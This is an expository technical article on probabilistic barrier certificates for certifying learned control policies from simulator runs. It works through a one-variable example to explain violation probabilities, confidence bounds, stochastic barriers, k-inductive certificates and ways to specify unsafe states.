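# Probabilistic barrier certificates for learned control policies with unknown dynamics

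## Policies, runs and the kinds of probability involved

A barrier certificate is a function of a system's state whose values define a region that the system does not leave. Control engineers use such functions to prove that a machine that starts in a safe state stays safe, and the classical proof uses the machine's equations of motion. Usable equations are seldom available for learned controllers. Their developers instead have a simulator and as many recorded runs as their budget allows. A certificate computed from recorded runs is a statement about several probabilities, and a reader who confuses them will overestimate what it proves.

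### States, policies and runs

The state of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one instant, such as the joint angles and speeds of a robot. A policy is a rule that picks an action from the current state. The rule is usually a neural network, whose weights come from reinforcement learning: training by trial and error on a numerical reward. The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. A run, or trajectory, is the sequence of states and actions from a start s₀ to a fixed last step, the horizon H. Singh and Easwaran (2024), in *PAS*, a method for certifying trained policies from simulator runs, write the probability of a run as a product:

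p₀(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Here p₀ is the distribution of initial states, π is the policy, and T is the transition model, which gives the probability of each next state. Once the policy is fixed, we can combine π and T into a single rule, called the closed-loop system, that describes how one state leads to the next without referring to actions.

Many simulators also return a cost at each step. Singh and Easwaran add up the costs over a run, discounting later steps, and count the run as safe if the total is at most a threshold α. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of rule in *CORE-RL*, a procedure for acceptance-testing policies whose vendors keep the internals secret. They call the threshold a safety budget.

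The running example has a single number x as its state. The environment moves by x' = x + a + w, where a is the action and w is a random push, uniform on [−0.3, 0.3] and fresh at every step. Training has produced the policy a = −0.2x, so the closed-loop system is

x' = 0.8x + w.

It starts with |x| at most 0.2 and must keep |x| at most 2. With a cost of 1 for each step spent beyond 2, and α = 0, a run is unsafe exactly when it breaks the limit. (With α = 3 a run could spend three steps outside and still pass.)

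With the equation, it takes one line to prove that |x| never reaches 2. If |x| is at most 1.5, the next |x| is at most 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.3 = 1.5, so a system that starts with |x| at most 0.2 never gets past 1.5. But the certifier, the person or program that has to vouch for the policy, doesn't know the 0.8 and sees only runs, which are lists of successive values of x such as 0.10, −0.12, 0.154.

### Why the equations are missing

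Collecting experience on physical robots is slow, costly and sometimes unsafe (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *PaletteSim*), so training often moves to simulation. A simulator computes the next state from the current state and the robot's commands, then repeats from there. Its rule for the next state can be hard to analyse. In *PaletteSim*, ordinary mechanics gives the motion of bodies through free space, but a neural network trained on 251,000 simulated trajectories from four physics engines supplies the effect of contacts. Nobody can write that network out as an equation and reason about it as one can about 0.8x + w.

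Hand-written engines are not much better in this respect. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, traced a series of failed robot episodes to one numerical constant in the collision code of the PhysX engine. When a robot set a can down in a thin-walled basket, the code sometimes calculated an overlap of about two centimetres between the can and the wall when they were not touching. The engine then removed the whole overlap in one four-millisecond step, which in one episode sent the can off at 22 metres per second. With a smaller constant, the same policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before. A faithful equation of motion for that simulator would have to include this constant and every other such detail in the program.

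*DRYVR* (2017), a verification tool for automotive systems, started from the observation that real control "models" mix simulation code, differential equations, block diagrams and hand-made look-up tables. Such a system is usually called a black box, which *ROVER* (2025) defines as a system whose internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about, so that only its inputs and outputs can be observed. A black-box simulator returns only runs and costs on request, but the certifier can restart it at will.

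### Four quantities

The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes randomness in how a system evolves from randomness in which data the certifier happened to collect. This is the main division, but the first kind needs splitting further because a run's starting state and its noise are both random.

With the limit at 2, every exit probability in the running example is zero, so we temporarily tighten the limit to 0.4 and look one step ahead.

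The exit probability p(x₀) is the chance, over the noise, that a run starting from x₀ breaks the limit within the horizon. Because x₀ is fixed, p(x₀) does not depend on any distribution of starts. From x₀ = 0.1, the next state is at most 0.38, so p is zero. From x₀ = 0.2, the next state is 0.16 + w, which passes the limit of 0.4 when w exceeds 0.24, with probability 0.1.

The violation probability ε is the chance that a new run breaks the limit when both the start and the noise are drawn at random. It is the average of p(x₀), the chance that a run starting at x₀ breaks the limit, over the chosen distribution of starts, and it applies only to that distribution. If x₀ is uniform on [−0.2, 0.2], ε is about 1.9%. If every run began at 0.2, it would be 10% with the same policy and environment. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees? (2025)*, a survey of the assumptions behind such results, found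 that many published safety guarantees hold only for a declared region of starts and may not carry over when the distribution of starts changes.

A certifier with only samples cannot compute ε, only put a ceiling on it, and the literature writes ε for the ceiling as well. The ceiling depends on the data, and the data might be freakish. Hence the confidence: *over the draw of the data set, the chance is at least 1−β that this is true: over the start and noise of a new run, the chance of a violation is at most ε.*

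Suppose the limit is again 2 and the certifier collects N runs, all of them clean. If the true violation probability were above ε, the chance of N clean runs would be below (1−ε)ᴺ. Setting (1−ε)ᴺ equal to β and solving for ε gives the ceiling on the violation probability. With a thousand clean runs and β = 0.01, the ceiling is 0.0046. GS and colleagues use the general form, the Clopper–Pearson bound. After k failures in N runs, the ceiling is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability β. Three failures in the thousand runs would raise it to about 0.010. The true violation probability in this example is zero, but no finite number of clean runs can lower the ceiling to zero.

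Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra runs, but lowering ε takes many. The number of clean runs required, N, is roughly ln(1/β)/ε, so reducing β from one in a hundred to one in a million triples N, while dividing ε by ten thousand multiplies N by ten thousand. Papers can therefore report confidences with many nines, but these don't measure how safe the policy is. At the same confidence of 99.999%, Singh and Easwaran report a safety probability of 0.997 for a well-trained navigation policy and 0.333 for a half-trained one.

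The fourth quantity, the exempt share η, is the largest share of states that a state-by-state guarantee may leave out. Such a guarantee has the form *with confidence 1−β over the data set, all states except a share of at most η have a probability of at most p, over the noise, of leaving the safe set*. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) proves statements of this form for a single step. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to the confidence and "approximately" to the tolerated violations. In the example with the limit at 0.4, the starts whose exit probability exceeds 5% are those with |x₀| above 0.1625. They make up 18.75% of the interval, so a guarantee with p = 0.05 would have to exempt that share.

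Markov's inequality converts ε, a bound on the average exit probability, into η, a bound on the share of starts whose exit probability exceeds p. If more than a share η of starts had exit probabilities above p, the average would be above ηp, so an average of at most ηp rules this out. The conversion is lossy. The ceiling of 0.0046 on the average implies that at most 4.6% of starts have an exit probability above 10%, but it only limits the share with an exit probability above 1% to 46%, which is a very weak guarantee. Getting both η and p down to 1% requires a ceiling of 0.0001, which takes about 46,000 clean runs at 99% confidence.

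A share must also be defined relative to a measure, which need not match where the system spends its time. Wu and colleagues use the uniform distribution on the safe set as a fixed measure of volume, arguing correctly that whether a state is safe does not depend on how often the system visits it. But on the interval from −2 to 2, an exempt share of 5% has a total length of 0.2, and the guarantee allows the exempt set to be [−0.1, 0.1], where the system of the running example spends about a quarter of its time.

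### A low average and a start that always fails

The average exit probability ε can be small even when exit is certain from some starts. Suppose the running example has only two possible starts, x = 0 with probability 0.999 and x = 0.2 with probability 0.001, and the trained network has a fault at exactly 0.2 that makes it push the system to about 3. From 0 the system stays within 1.5 as before, and because the noise is continuous, it has zero probability of landing on exactly 0.2 later. The exit probability is therefore 0 from x = 0 and 1 from x = 0.2, which makes ε equal to 0.001.

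The probability that a thousand runs all miss the bad start is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If they do, the certifier reports with 99% confidence that ε is at most 0.0046. That bound is correct, but the system still fails every time it starts from 0.2.

Less extreme cases occur in practice. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems (2025)* reports three weeks of simulation of a car with a noisy sensor at an intersection, in four scenarios. The failure rate was 1.45 in a million in the South scenario and 757 in a million in the North scenario, about five hundred times higher. Because South received by far the most runs, pooling all 770 million runs into one sample gives about 6.5 failures in a million, less than a hundredth of the rate in North.

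A guarantee for each start separately requires more knowledge. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, obtain one by assuming that the equations are known and only the noise distribution is unknown, so they can compute the effect of each sampled disturbance from any start. They show that for each start, with confidence 1−β over the sampled noise, the exit probability is at most a stated value. Because "for each start" comes before the confidence statement, the data sets for which the bound fails may differ between starts. For two starts and β = 0.01, adding the failure probabilities gives a confidence of at least 98% that both bounds hold together, and the confidence guaranteed this way falls as more starts are included.

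### Independent, identically distributed samples

The calculation with (1−ε)ᴺ assumes that the runs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). The N factors can be multiplied because the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of another. The factors are equal because every run draws its starting state and noise from the same distribution. The conclusion applies only to a new run from that distribution. Sampling bounds for barrier certificates are more elaborate, but they rely on the same assumption.

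According to GS and colleagues, the certifier must draw a new start and new noise for every episode and reset the simulator completely in between, so that nothing carries over. One long run cannot replace many short ones. In the running example, each state keeps 80% of the one before, so a thousand consecutive states estimate the average state only about as precisely as 111 independent ones. Someone who knew the 0.8 could correct for this, but the certifier does not know it.

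Filtering scenes causes a different problem. RoboTwin, a benchmark for robot policies, first runs a scripted demonstration on each random scene and scores the policy only on scenes where the demonstration succeeds. On the can-and-basket task, Zhou and colleagues counted 22 skipped scenes, and in 16 of them the demonstration had hit the same collision fault that spoils policies' episodes. A bound computed from the scored episodes therefore covers only scenes that pass the filter, though the episodes may well be independent of one another.

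Samples can also lose their independence inside a proof. The 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues corrects an earlier theorem that applied a sampling bound twice, once over states and once over times. Using the same time samples in both steps invalidated the guarantee, and the repair needs fresh samples for the inner step. Wu and colleagues also object to another method that uses the same β at several stages of inference, because if ten statements each fail with probability 0.01, the probability that at least one fails can be as high as 0.1.

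When independent runs are not available, a certificate must rest on some other assumption and should state it. Samari and colleagues review the candidates. One is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change, which extends a check at each point of a grid to the gaps between the points. For a system without noise this removes both ε and β, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and someone must supply the constant. Another is known structure. If the certifier knew that the example was linear and had no noise, a single observed step from 1 to 0.8 would determine the whole equation; for larger linear systems, one sufficiently varied run can do the same. In monotone systems, runs that start in a certain order stay in that order, so a few extreme runs can represent all those between them. Conformal prediction, a statistical method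 for attaching error margins to predictions, requires only exchangeability, which means that the order of the samples carries no information.

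## What a barrier certificate is and what it proves

Suppose for now that the certifier knows the equation of the closed-loop system. It then needs no samples, and the guarantee no longer includes the confidence 1−β or the exempt share η. The task is to prove, without following every run, that no run reaches an unsafe state.

A barrier certificate is a function h that assigns a number to each state x and meets three conditions. Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, state them for systems that move in discrete steps:

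- Start condition: h(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state x.
- Unsafe condition: h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state x.
- Step condition: if h(x) ≥ 0, then h(x') ≥ 0 for every state x' that can follow x.

Safety follows by induction. The start condition ensures that every run begins with h ≥ 0, and the step condition ensures that if h ≥ 0 after t steps, then h ≥ 0 after t + 1. Every state of the run therefore has h ≥ 0, however long the run is, and the unsafe condition ensures that no such state is unsafe.

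The states with h ≥ 0 form the barrier region, which must satisfy two conditions. The first is invariance, which means the system can't leave the region. This depends on the dynamics, not on which states are unsafe. The second is separation, which means the region contains all the starting states and none of the unsafe ones. We can check this from the sets of starting and unsafe states without knowing the dynamics.

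A function can separate the starting states from the unsafe states without satisfying the step condition, and vice versa. In the running example, x' = 0.8x + w with |w| at most 0.3, the starting states have |x| at most 0.2 and the unsafe states have |x| above 2. The constant function h = 1 satisfies the step condition trivially, but its region includes the unsafe states. The function h = 1 − |x| separates the two sets but fails the step condition, because the system can move from x = 1 to x = 1.1, where h is negative.

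The function h(x) = 1.5 − |x| is at least 1.3 on the starting states and below −0.5 on the unsafe ones. It meets the step condition because, as the previous section showed, if |x| is at most 1.5, then |x'| is too. Since |x'| is at most 0.8|x| + 0.3, we also have h(x') ≥ 0.8h(x), so when h is positive it falls by at most a fifth in one step. Luo and Ma mention a stricter definition that requires an inequality of this kind at every state.

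The same system has other certificates, such as 2 − |x|, because the interval from −R to R is invariant whenever 0.8R + 0.3 is at most R, which holds for every R of at least 1.5. Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, considers this freedom an advantage over methods that look for the smallest invariant set around the starting states. That set can be very hard to find, and a proof needs only an invariant region that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones.

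### Where the idea came from

Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates to safety verification in their 2004 paper *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*. The certificates had previously been used to test whether a nonlinear model was consistent with data. Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with sudden switches of mode, such as a heater controlled by a thermostat. Most methods for verifying them computed the set of all reachable states, exactly or approximately, but a barrier certificate makes that computation unnecessary. For systems described by polynomials, Prajna and Jadbabaie also showed how to search for a certificate automatically by turning each inequality into a requirement that some polynomial be a sum of squares, which optimisation software can handle.

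In a two-variable example from Prajna's thesis, the starting set is a disc that includes some points from which the system approaches an equilibrium ever more slowly without reaching it. Computing reachable states forward over a finite time therefore can't verify safety exactly, but a degree-four polynomial barrier certificate proves that no run from the disc ever reaches the unsafe set.

The 2004 paper uses the opposite sign, with B ≤ 0 on the safe side. It also works in continuous time, where there is no next step, so its third condition requires that B not be increasing wherever B = 0. This condition is slightly too weak. In an example from Prajna's thesis, x starts at −1 or below and increases at constant speed 1, the unsafe set begins at 1, and B = x³. The rate of change of B is 3x², which is zero at x = 0, the only state where B = 0. All three 2004 conditions therefore hold, but the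 system still crosses the barrier and enters the unsafe set. The thesis fixes this by requiring B to be strictly decreasing wherever it is zero. The discrete-time proof doesn't have this problem because it goes from one state to the next without using a rate of change.

### Lyapunov functions and control barrier functions

Prajna and Jadbabaie compare their certificates to Lyapunov functions, the standard tool for proving that a system settles down. A Lyapunov function is zero at a resting point, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every run, so the system approaches the resting point. Without noise, x² is a Lyapunov function for the running example, because each step multiplies it by 0.64. A barrier certificate needs no resting point and allows the system to keep moving inside its region forever. But it must separate the starting states from the unsafe ones, whereas the definition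 of a Lyapunov function doesn't involve unsafe states. A Lyapunov function can be used to build a certificate if one of its level sets lies between the starting states and the unsafe ones. In the noise-free example, 1 − x² is such a certificate.

Luo and Ma explain that engineers use a control barrier function to find an action that meets the safety requirement, whereas a barrier certificate concerns a closed-loop system whose policy is already fixed. In the environment x' = x + a + w at x = 1.5, any action between −2.7 and −0.3 keeps the next state within 1.5 of zero for every possible push w, so a control barrier function for this region exists. The trained policy picks a = −0.2 × 1.5 = −0.3, which is just enough. A policy that always picks a = 0 would let the system drift out of the region, so no barrier certificate could prove that policy safe, even though the control barrier function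 would be the same.

### Noise without a limit

If the push is Gaussian instead of uniform, with the same variance of 0.03, no bounded region is invariant, because a Gaussian variable exceeds any given number with positive probability. From x = 1.5, the next state is above 1.5 with a probability of about 4%. A wider interval makes escape less likely but never impossible. The step condition therefore fails for every h that excludes the unsafe states, even though a 20-step run starting from |x| at most 0.2 has less than a one in ten billion chance of passing 2.

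Prajna's thesis explains that random inputs seldom have a hard limit, so a worst-case analysis usually finds the system unsafe. *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2004) gives an upper bound on the probability that the system leaves the safe region, instead of a proof that it never does.

The version for a limited number of steps, as Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*, set it out, uses a function B for which small values are safe:

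- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state x.
- From every safe state x, the expected value of B(x') is at most B(x) + c, for some constant c ≥ 0.

The probability that a run from x₀ reaches an unsafe state within T steps is then at most

B(x₀) + cT,

where T is a number of steps, not the transition model of the previous section. To derive the bound, imagine that each run stops for good at the first unsafe state it reaches. While a run is moving, B grows by at most c per step on average. Once the run has stopped, B no longer changes. After T steps the expected value of B is therefore at most B(x₀) + cT. But every run that has stopped contributes at least 1 to that expectation, and no other run contributes less than 0, so the expectation is at least as large as the probability of having stopped. (Without the stopping rule, a run could leave the safe set and return before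 step T, and the calculation would miss it.)

This bounds the exit probability p(x₀), and averaging the bound over the starting distribution gives a ceiling on the violation probability ε.

### Supermartingales and Ville's inequality

When c = 0, B never increases on average, whatever the current state, so its values along a run form a supermartingale. The bound becomes B(x₀) for every T and therefore also holds for infinite runs. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which states that a nonnegative supermartingale starting at B(x₀) ever reaches λ with probability at most B(x₀)/λ. Prajna's thesis uses the inequality with λ = 1.

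The inequality can be exact. Suppose x starts at 1 and at each step doubles with probability 1/3 or halves with probability 2/3. Its expected value never changes, so if values of 8 or more are unsafe, B = x/8 is a stochastic barrier with c = 0. This barrier gives an upper bound of 1/8 on the probability of ever reaching 8, which is also the true probability.

In the running example with Gaussian noise, c = 0 gives no useful bound. The noise will eventually push the system past 2 with probability 1, so by Ville's inequality any B with c = 0 must have B(x₀) ≥ 1. A positive c allows a useful bound over a limited time. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) describes how later work relaxed the supermartingale condition in this way. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic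 Distributions*, also find that the literature on known models uses Ville's inequality for unlimited horizons and a growth allowance c for limited ones.

### How loose the bound can be

Return to the uniform noise, for which the true exit probability is zero, and try B = x²/4. It equals 1 at |x| = 2, as it should. The push has mean 0 and variance 0.03, so the expected value of x'² is 0.64x² + 0.03. Dividing by 4 shows that the expected value of B(x') is 0.64B(x) + 0.0075, and c = 0.0075 will do. A run from x₀ = 0.2 has B(x₀) = 0.01, and for T = 20 the bound is

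0.01 + 0.0075 × 20 = 0.16.

With only this B, a certifier could not rule out a failure in one run out of six. After 132 steps the bound reaches 1 and no longer limits the probability of failure.

Most of the excess comes from the constant c. The bound adds c = 0.0075 for every step, but B grows by that much on average only at x = 0, and it shrinks on average whenever |x| is above 0.29. The true expected value of B after 20 steps is about 0.021. This remaining part of the bound arises because runs that stay safe also have positive values of B, which the derivation counts as if they came from exits.

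Engineers call a bound of this kind conservative: it is correct, but it can make a safe system look dangerous. Mazouz and colleagues attribute some of the conservatism to using the same B however many steps remain, and they allow B to change from step to step. In the running example, this helps only a little. With i steps left, one can use

B(x, i) = 1 − 0.9925ⁱ(1 − x²/4),

which needs no growth allowance at all, and the bound for 20 steps falls from 0.16 to 0.148. Switching to a polynomial of degree four helps much more. With B = x⁴/16, a c of about 0.00045 is enough, and the bound drops to 0.009. The best choice is not a polynomial. The function that is zero up to |x| = 1.5 and equals 2|x| − 3 beyond it never increases from any safe state, so c = 0, B(x₀) = 0 and the bound is zero.

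That last function works only because the push can never exceed 0.3. The calculation for x²/4 used only the mean and variance of the noise, so the bound of 0.16 also holds for the Gaussian push. The bound is loose partly because it covers every noise distribution with that mean and variance.

### When the search fails

Software searches for a certificate within a chosen family of functions, such as polynomials up to some degree or neural networks of a given size. If it finds none, the system may be unsafe, or it may be safe but have no certificate in that family. Samari and colleagues conclude that a failed search doesn't show whether the system is safe. Proving a system unsafe requires other evidence, such as a run that reaches an unsafe state.

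One of Prajna's examples shows how much the guarantee can depend on the search for a certificate. A controller switches on and off to keep a variable below 5 in magnitude despite a disturbance. The first search proved safety for disturbances of up to 0.005. The second applied the condition on the rate of change only near the barrier instead of everywhere, and reached 0.625. The third adjusted the certificate again and reached 1, which is 200 times the first bound for the same system.

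For discrete-time systems with bounded disturbances, a certificate always exists if the system is safe. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) gives this as a standard theorem. If the system is safe, the function h that is 1 on every state some run can reach and −1 on all others meets all three conditions. But writing down this h requires already knowing the reachable states, and the method was meant to avoid computing them. In continuous time, Prajna proved a similar result under extra assumptions, which exclude a resting point inside the region under study.

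Given the theorem, a failed search shows only that the search did not find a certificate in the chosen family, not that a safe system lacks one. Remedies include enlarging the family and relaxing the step condition so that functions already in the family qualify.

### k-inductive certificates

*Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems via k-Inductive Barrier Certificates* (Anand, Murali and colleagues, 2021) takes the second route, using k-induction, a technique from software verification. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of its conditions for systems without noise. Stated in terms of h, the conditions allow the function to fall by up to a fixed amount r in a single step, but from any state with h ≥ 0 it must be at least as high after k steps as at the start. The unsafe states must therefore lie lower,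 at h < −(k−1)r.

The proof is again an induction, but in blocks of k steps. A run that begins with h ≥ 0 also has h ≥ 0 after k steps, after 2k steps, and so on. Between those moments h can decrease at most k−1 times, by at most r each time, so it stays above the values it takes at unsafe states. With k = 1, the rule is that h must never decrease while the run is inside the region. This is stricter than the step condition, which lets h decrease as long as it stays at or above zero.

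A system with two variables shows the benefit. Let y' = 1.5z and z' = 0.5y, where both variables start between −1 and 1, and a state is unsafe if either variable exceeds 2 in size. The starting square, with h equal to 1 minus the larger of |y| and |z|, fails the step condition because the state y = 0, z = 1 moves to y = 1.5, z = 0, where h is −0.5. But after two steps, both variables have shrunk to three quarters of their original size. With k = 2 and r = 0.5, the square passes, since h falls by at most 0.5 in one step from inside it and is below −1 on the unsafe states.

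An ordinary certificate also exists here, as the theorem guarantees. The rectangle with |y| at most 1.5 and |z| at most 1 is invariant, contains the starting square and avoids the unsafe states. For safe discrete-time systems without noise, ordinary certificates can be missing only within a chosen family of functions. Samari and colleagues' statement that k-inductive certificates can help where ordinary ones "fail to exist" therefore holds for these systems only in that sense. In this example, a search limited to squares needs k = 2, but a search that allows rectangles does not.

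*k-Inductive Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Anand, Murali and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to systems with noise, where the expected value of B may increase temporarily. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) combines several functions into one bound on the probability of staying safe.

The relaxation makes certification harder because it requires analyzing k steps of the dynamics at once. If the rule for one step is a polynomial of degree three, the rule for two steps can have degree nine and the rule for three steps degree 27.

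## Why a barrier needs a statement of what is unsafe

A certifier who has no list of unsafe states could drop the unsafe condition and look for an h that meets only the start and step conditions. That search always succeeds, and the result is worthless:

1. The constant function h = 1 meets both conditions for every closed-loop system.
2. Its barrier region is the whole state space, including every unsafe state, whichever those are.
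3. A test that every system passes cannot distinguish a safe policy from an unsafe one.
4. A safety certificate therefore needs a further condition that rules some states out.

The dynamics cannot determine which states are unsafe. In the running example, the smallest invariant region around the starting states is the interval from −1.5 to 1.5. This shows where the system can go, but not whether those states are safe. The policy is safe if the limit is 2, but if the limit is 1, five large pushes in a row take the system from 0.2 past it. The policy, the noise and the recorded states are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them alone can give the right answer for both limits.

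Singh and Easwaran use a definition of a barrier certificate that contains only the start and step conditions, so a constant h satisfies it. Their method has to exclude bad behaviour through a separate limit on the cost of each run.

### What it takes to list the unsafe states

In the classical definition, the unsafe set contains the states the system must not enter. A short rule can define this set without listing its members, as "|x| above 2" does for infinitely many states. Singh and Easwaran argue that defining the set may not be feasible in large state spaces, because it would mean going through the whole space with a cost function. But the difficulty comes from the lack of a short rule, not from size alone. In one of their tests, a car on a hill is unsafe at any position below −0.95, and that rule would be just as short if the state had a thousand other variables.

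Camera images show most clearly why unsafe states can be hard to specify. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) uses colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. As a state, each image is a list of 12,288 numbers with 256 possible values each, so the number of possible images has about 29,600 digits. Whether a car is touching a wall is simple to express in terms of the car's position, but not in terms of pixel values.

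Other unsafe sets are hard to define even when the state has few variables. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) gives the example of tailgating. A good driver can show how to avoid it more easily than write down which combinations of gap and speed count as too close.

Sometimes the observed state omits a variable that affects safety. In *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*, Jing and Nakahira (2025) describe a child who runs out from behind a bus when the car is too close to stop. They still define safety using only the observed state, so the state counts as unsafe only once the child is in view. Their method therefore limits the long-term probability of failure, which they estimate from data.

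A harm can also belong to a sequence of states and to no single one. Suppose a road has an average speed limit of 60 km/h over a stretch of 5 km, so that a car must take at least five minutes. Three cars drive it:

- Car A does 40 km/h for the first half and 80 for the second, and takes 5.6 minutes.
- Car B does 60 throughout and takes exactly five minutes.
- Car C does 60 for the first half and 80 for the second, and takes 4.4 minutes.

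Only car C breaks the limit, but every combination of position and speed it passes through also occurs in one of the two legal runs. No set of positions and speeds can therefore distinguish its run from the legal ones. Adding a clock to the state solves this, because the unsafe states are then those at the end of the stretch with the clock reading less than five minutes. The same method works for any harm that depends on a known summary of the past, but someone has to identify each summary, and each one adds a variable to the state.

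The list of unsafe states can leave out states from which failure is unavoidable, such as that of a car one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 20 metres per second. If the list contains collisions, the step condition keeps that state out of the safe region. But methods that train h on labelled examples need such states labelled as unsafe too, and Yang and Sibai point out that it is often far from obvious which states those are.

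### Three substitutes that still ask about harm

Researchers have replaced the list with four kinds of information:

| Substitute | What somebody must supply | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Membership test | Yes or no: is this state in the safe set? | Any state the certifier asks about |
| Step cost | A number | Each state on a sampled run |
| Run label | Safe or unsafe | Each sampled run as a whole |
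| Safe data | Runs known to be safe | Only the states in those runs |

The 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues uses a membership test. They set h to a negative constant outside the safe set and to a polynomial that cannot be negative inside it. This guarantees the correct signs of h on every state, which sampling cannot reliably check, so only the step condition remains to be tested on sampled transitions. Since h is constant outside the set, the certifier must detect that a transition left the set, but not where it ended. Wu and colleagues add that if a prediction puts the next state outside, the system need not actually go there. A true black box provides no such prediction, though on a physical machine an emergency stop at the boundary would supply the same information.

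The drawback is that the barrier region is now the entire safe set, including states from which the next step leaves it. Take the two-variable system of the previous section, y' = 1.5z and z' = 0.5y, with a limit of 2 on the size of each variable. Every run from the starting square is safe, and a rectangle inside the limits proves it. But from any state with |z| above 4/3, the next y exceeds 2 in size. Those states make up a third of the safe set, so a guarantee of this form would have to exempt a share η of at least one third.

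Step costs, as used in Singh and Easwaran's method, give the certifier information only about the states that runs visit. Unlike a yes-or-no label, a cost can express how bad a state is, but someone must choose the threshold α.

In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) label each run, rather than each state, as safe or unsafe. A run label can express the average speed limit directly, but a barrier function h cannot, because it assigns a value to each state separately and all of car C's states also occur in legal runs. The three cars' labels are enough to estimate how often the policy breaks the limit, but h can exclude the offence only if the state includes the clock.

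### Learning from safe data alone

The remaining substitute, recordings of an expert such as a human driver, needs no example of harm. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) use such recordings to learn a control barrier function, assuming that the equations of motion are known. A control barrier function is not a certificate for a fixed policy, but both must rule out some states.

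The method draws a ball of fixed radius around each recorded state, joins the balls into one data region, and surrounds that region with a thin layer of artificial points labeled unsafe. It then searches for an h that is clearly positive at the recorded states (except those too close to the layer), is clearly negative at the artificial points, and satisfies the continuous-time version of the step condition under the expert's actions. If the Lipschitz constants are known and the points are dense enough, this proves that h is a valid barrier.

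The artificial points serve as the unsafe set. Without them, a positive constant would again pass every check. But the points only mark the edge of the data, and the proof also requires the data region to lie inside the true safe set. Robey and colleagues say this is easy to arrange by shrinking the balls or omitting some recorded states. Doing so requires knowing where the true boundary is, or at least that the expert always kept a certain distance from it.

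In Robey and colleagues' first test, both coordinates had to stay at or below 1, and the expert moved in circles of radius about 0.3 around the origin. With artificial unsafe points at radii of about 0.1 and 0.5, the method certified a ring between radii of about 0.23 and 0.4. The area enclosed by the ring is safe, but the method treats it as unsafe because the expert never went there. Robey and colleagues call such points "perhaps counter-intuitive" and show that these points can be left out wherever the system would have to cross the certified region before reaching danger.

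The second test involved two simulated aircraft that had to stay at least 0.5 apart. Its unsafe points came from states with a separation of at most 0.55, which is the collision rule slightly enlarged, so the test doesn't show that safe data alone are enough. The number of points needed is also a limit, as with any grid. The aircraft test has six variables, so halving the spacing takes 64 times as many points.

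*Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to camera images in the driving simulator CARLA. The method no longer needs exact equations, but it needs approximate models of the motion and of how an image relates to the state, each with a known error bound. It also assumes that an image determines the state uniquely. The proof still refers to a geometric safe set, such as all states that keep a minimum distance.

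Castañeda and colleagues need only images and actions from safe demonstrations, and they learn the dynamics as well. One network compresses each image to a short list of numbers, and another learns which actions the demonstrator tends to choose in each state. The method then picks actions that the demonstrator would be unlikely to take, predicts the states they would lead to one step later, and labels those states unsafe. After training, h is used to filter another controller's actions, changing each one as little as possible while keeping the system close to the demonstrations.

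Castañeda and colleagues tested the filter on controllers that ignore safety. In a simulated room with an obstacle, it reduced the share of time the robot spent in collision or outside the room from 46.72% to 0.28%. In a simulated corridor, where the unfiltered car only drove straight ahead, it reduced the share of time in contact with a wall from 81% to 1.56%. At its strictest setting, a simpler filter that had no barrier and blocked actions unlike the demonstrator's reached 2.48% in the room and 8.78% in the corridor, and it interfered more. The barrier therefore did more than recognise unfamiliar actions. But the researchers state that they have no invariance guarantee, because training encourages the barrier conditions only at separate points. The percentages come from 20 simulations per task and are not a certificate.

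Yang and Sibai later tested the methods of Castañeda and colleagues and of Lindemann and colleagues on four simulated tasks with known, low-dimensional states, and compared them with a barrier trained on true safety labels. On an inverted pendulum, the collision rate was 2.8% with Castañeda's method, 5.0% with Lindemann's and 0.6% with true labels. On a quadrotor, the rates were 65.7%, 75.0% and 1.5%, respectively. In the simplest task, steering a robot around a circular obstacle, the robot had no collisions with Lindemann's method but reached its goal in only 9.8% of runs, compared with 86.2% with true labels.

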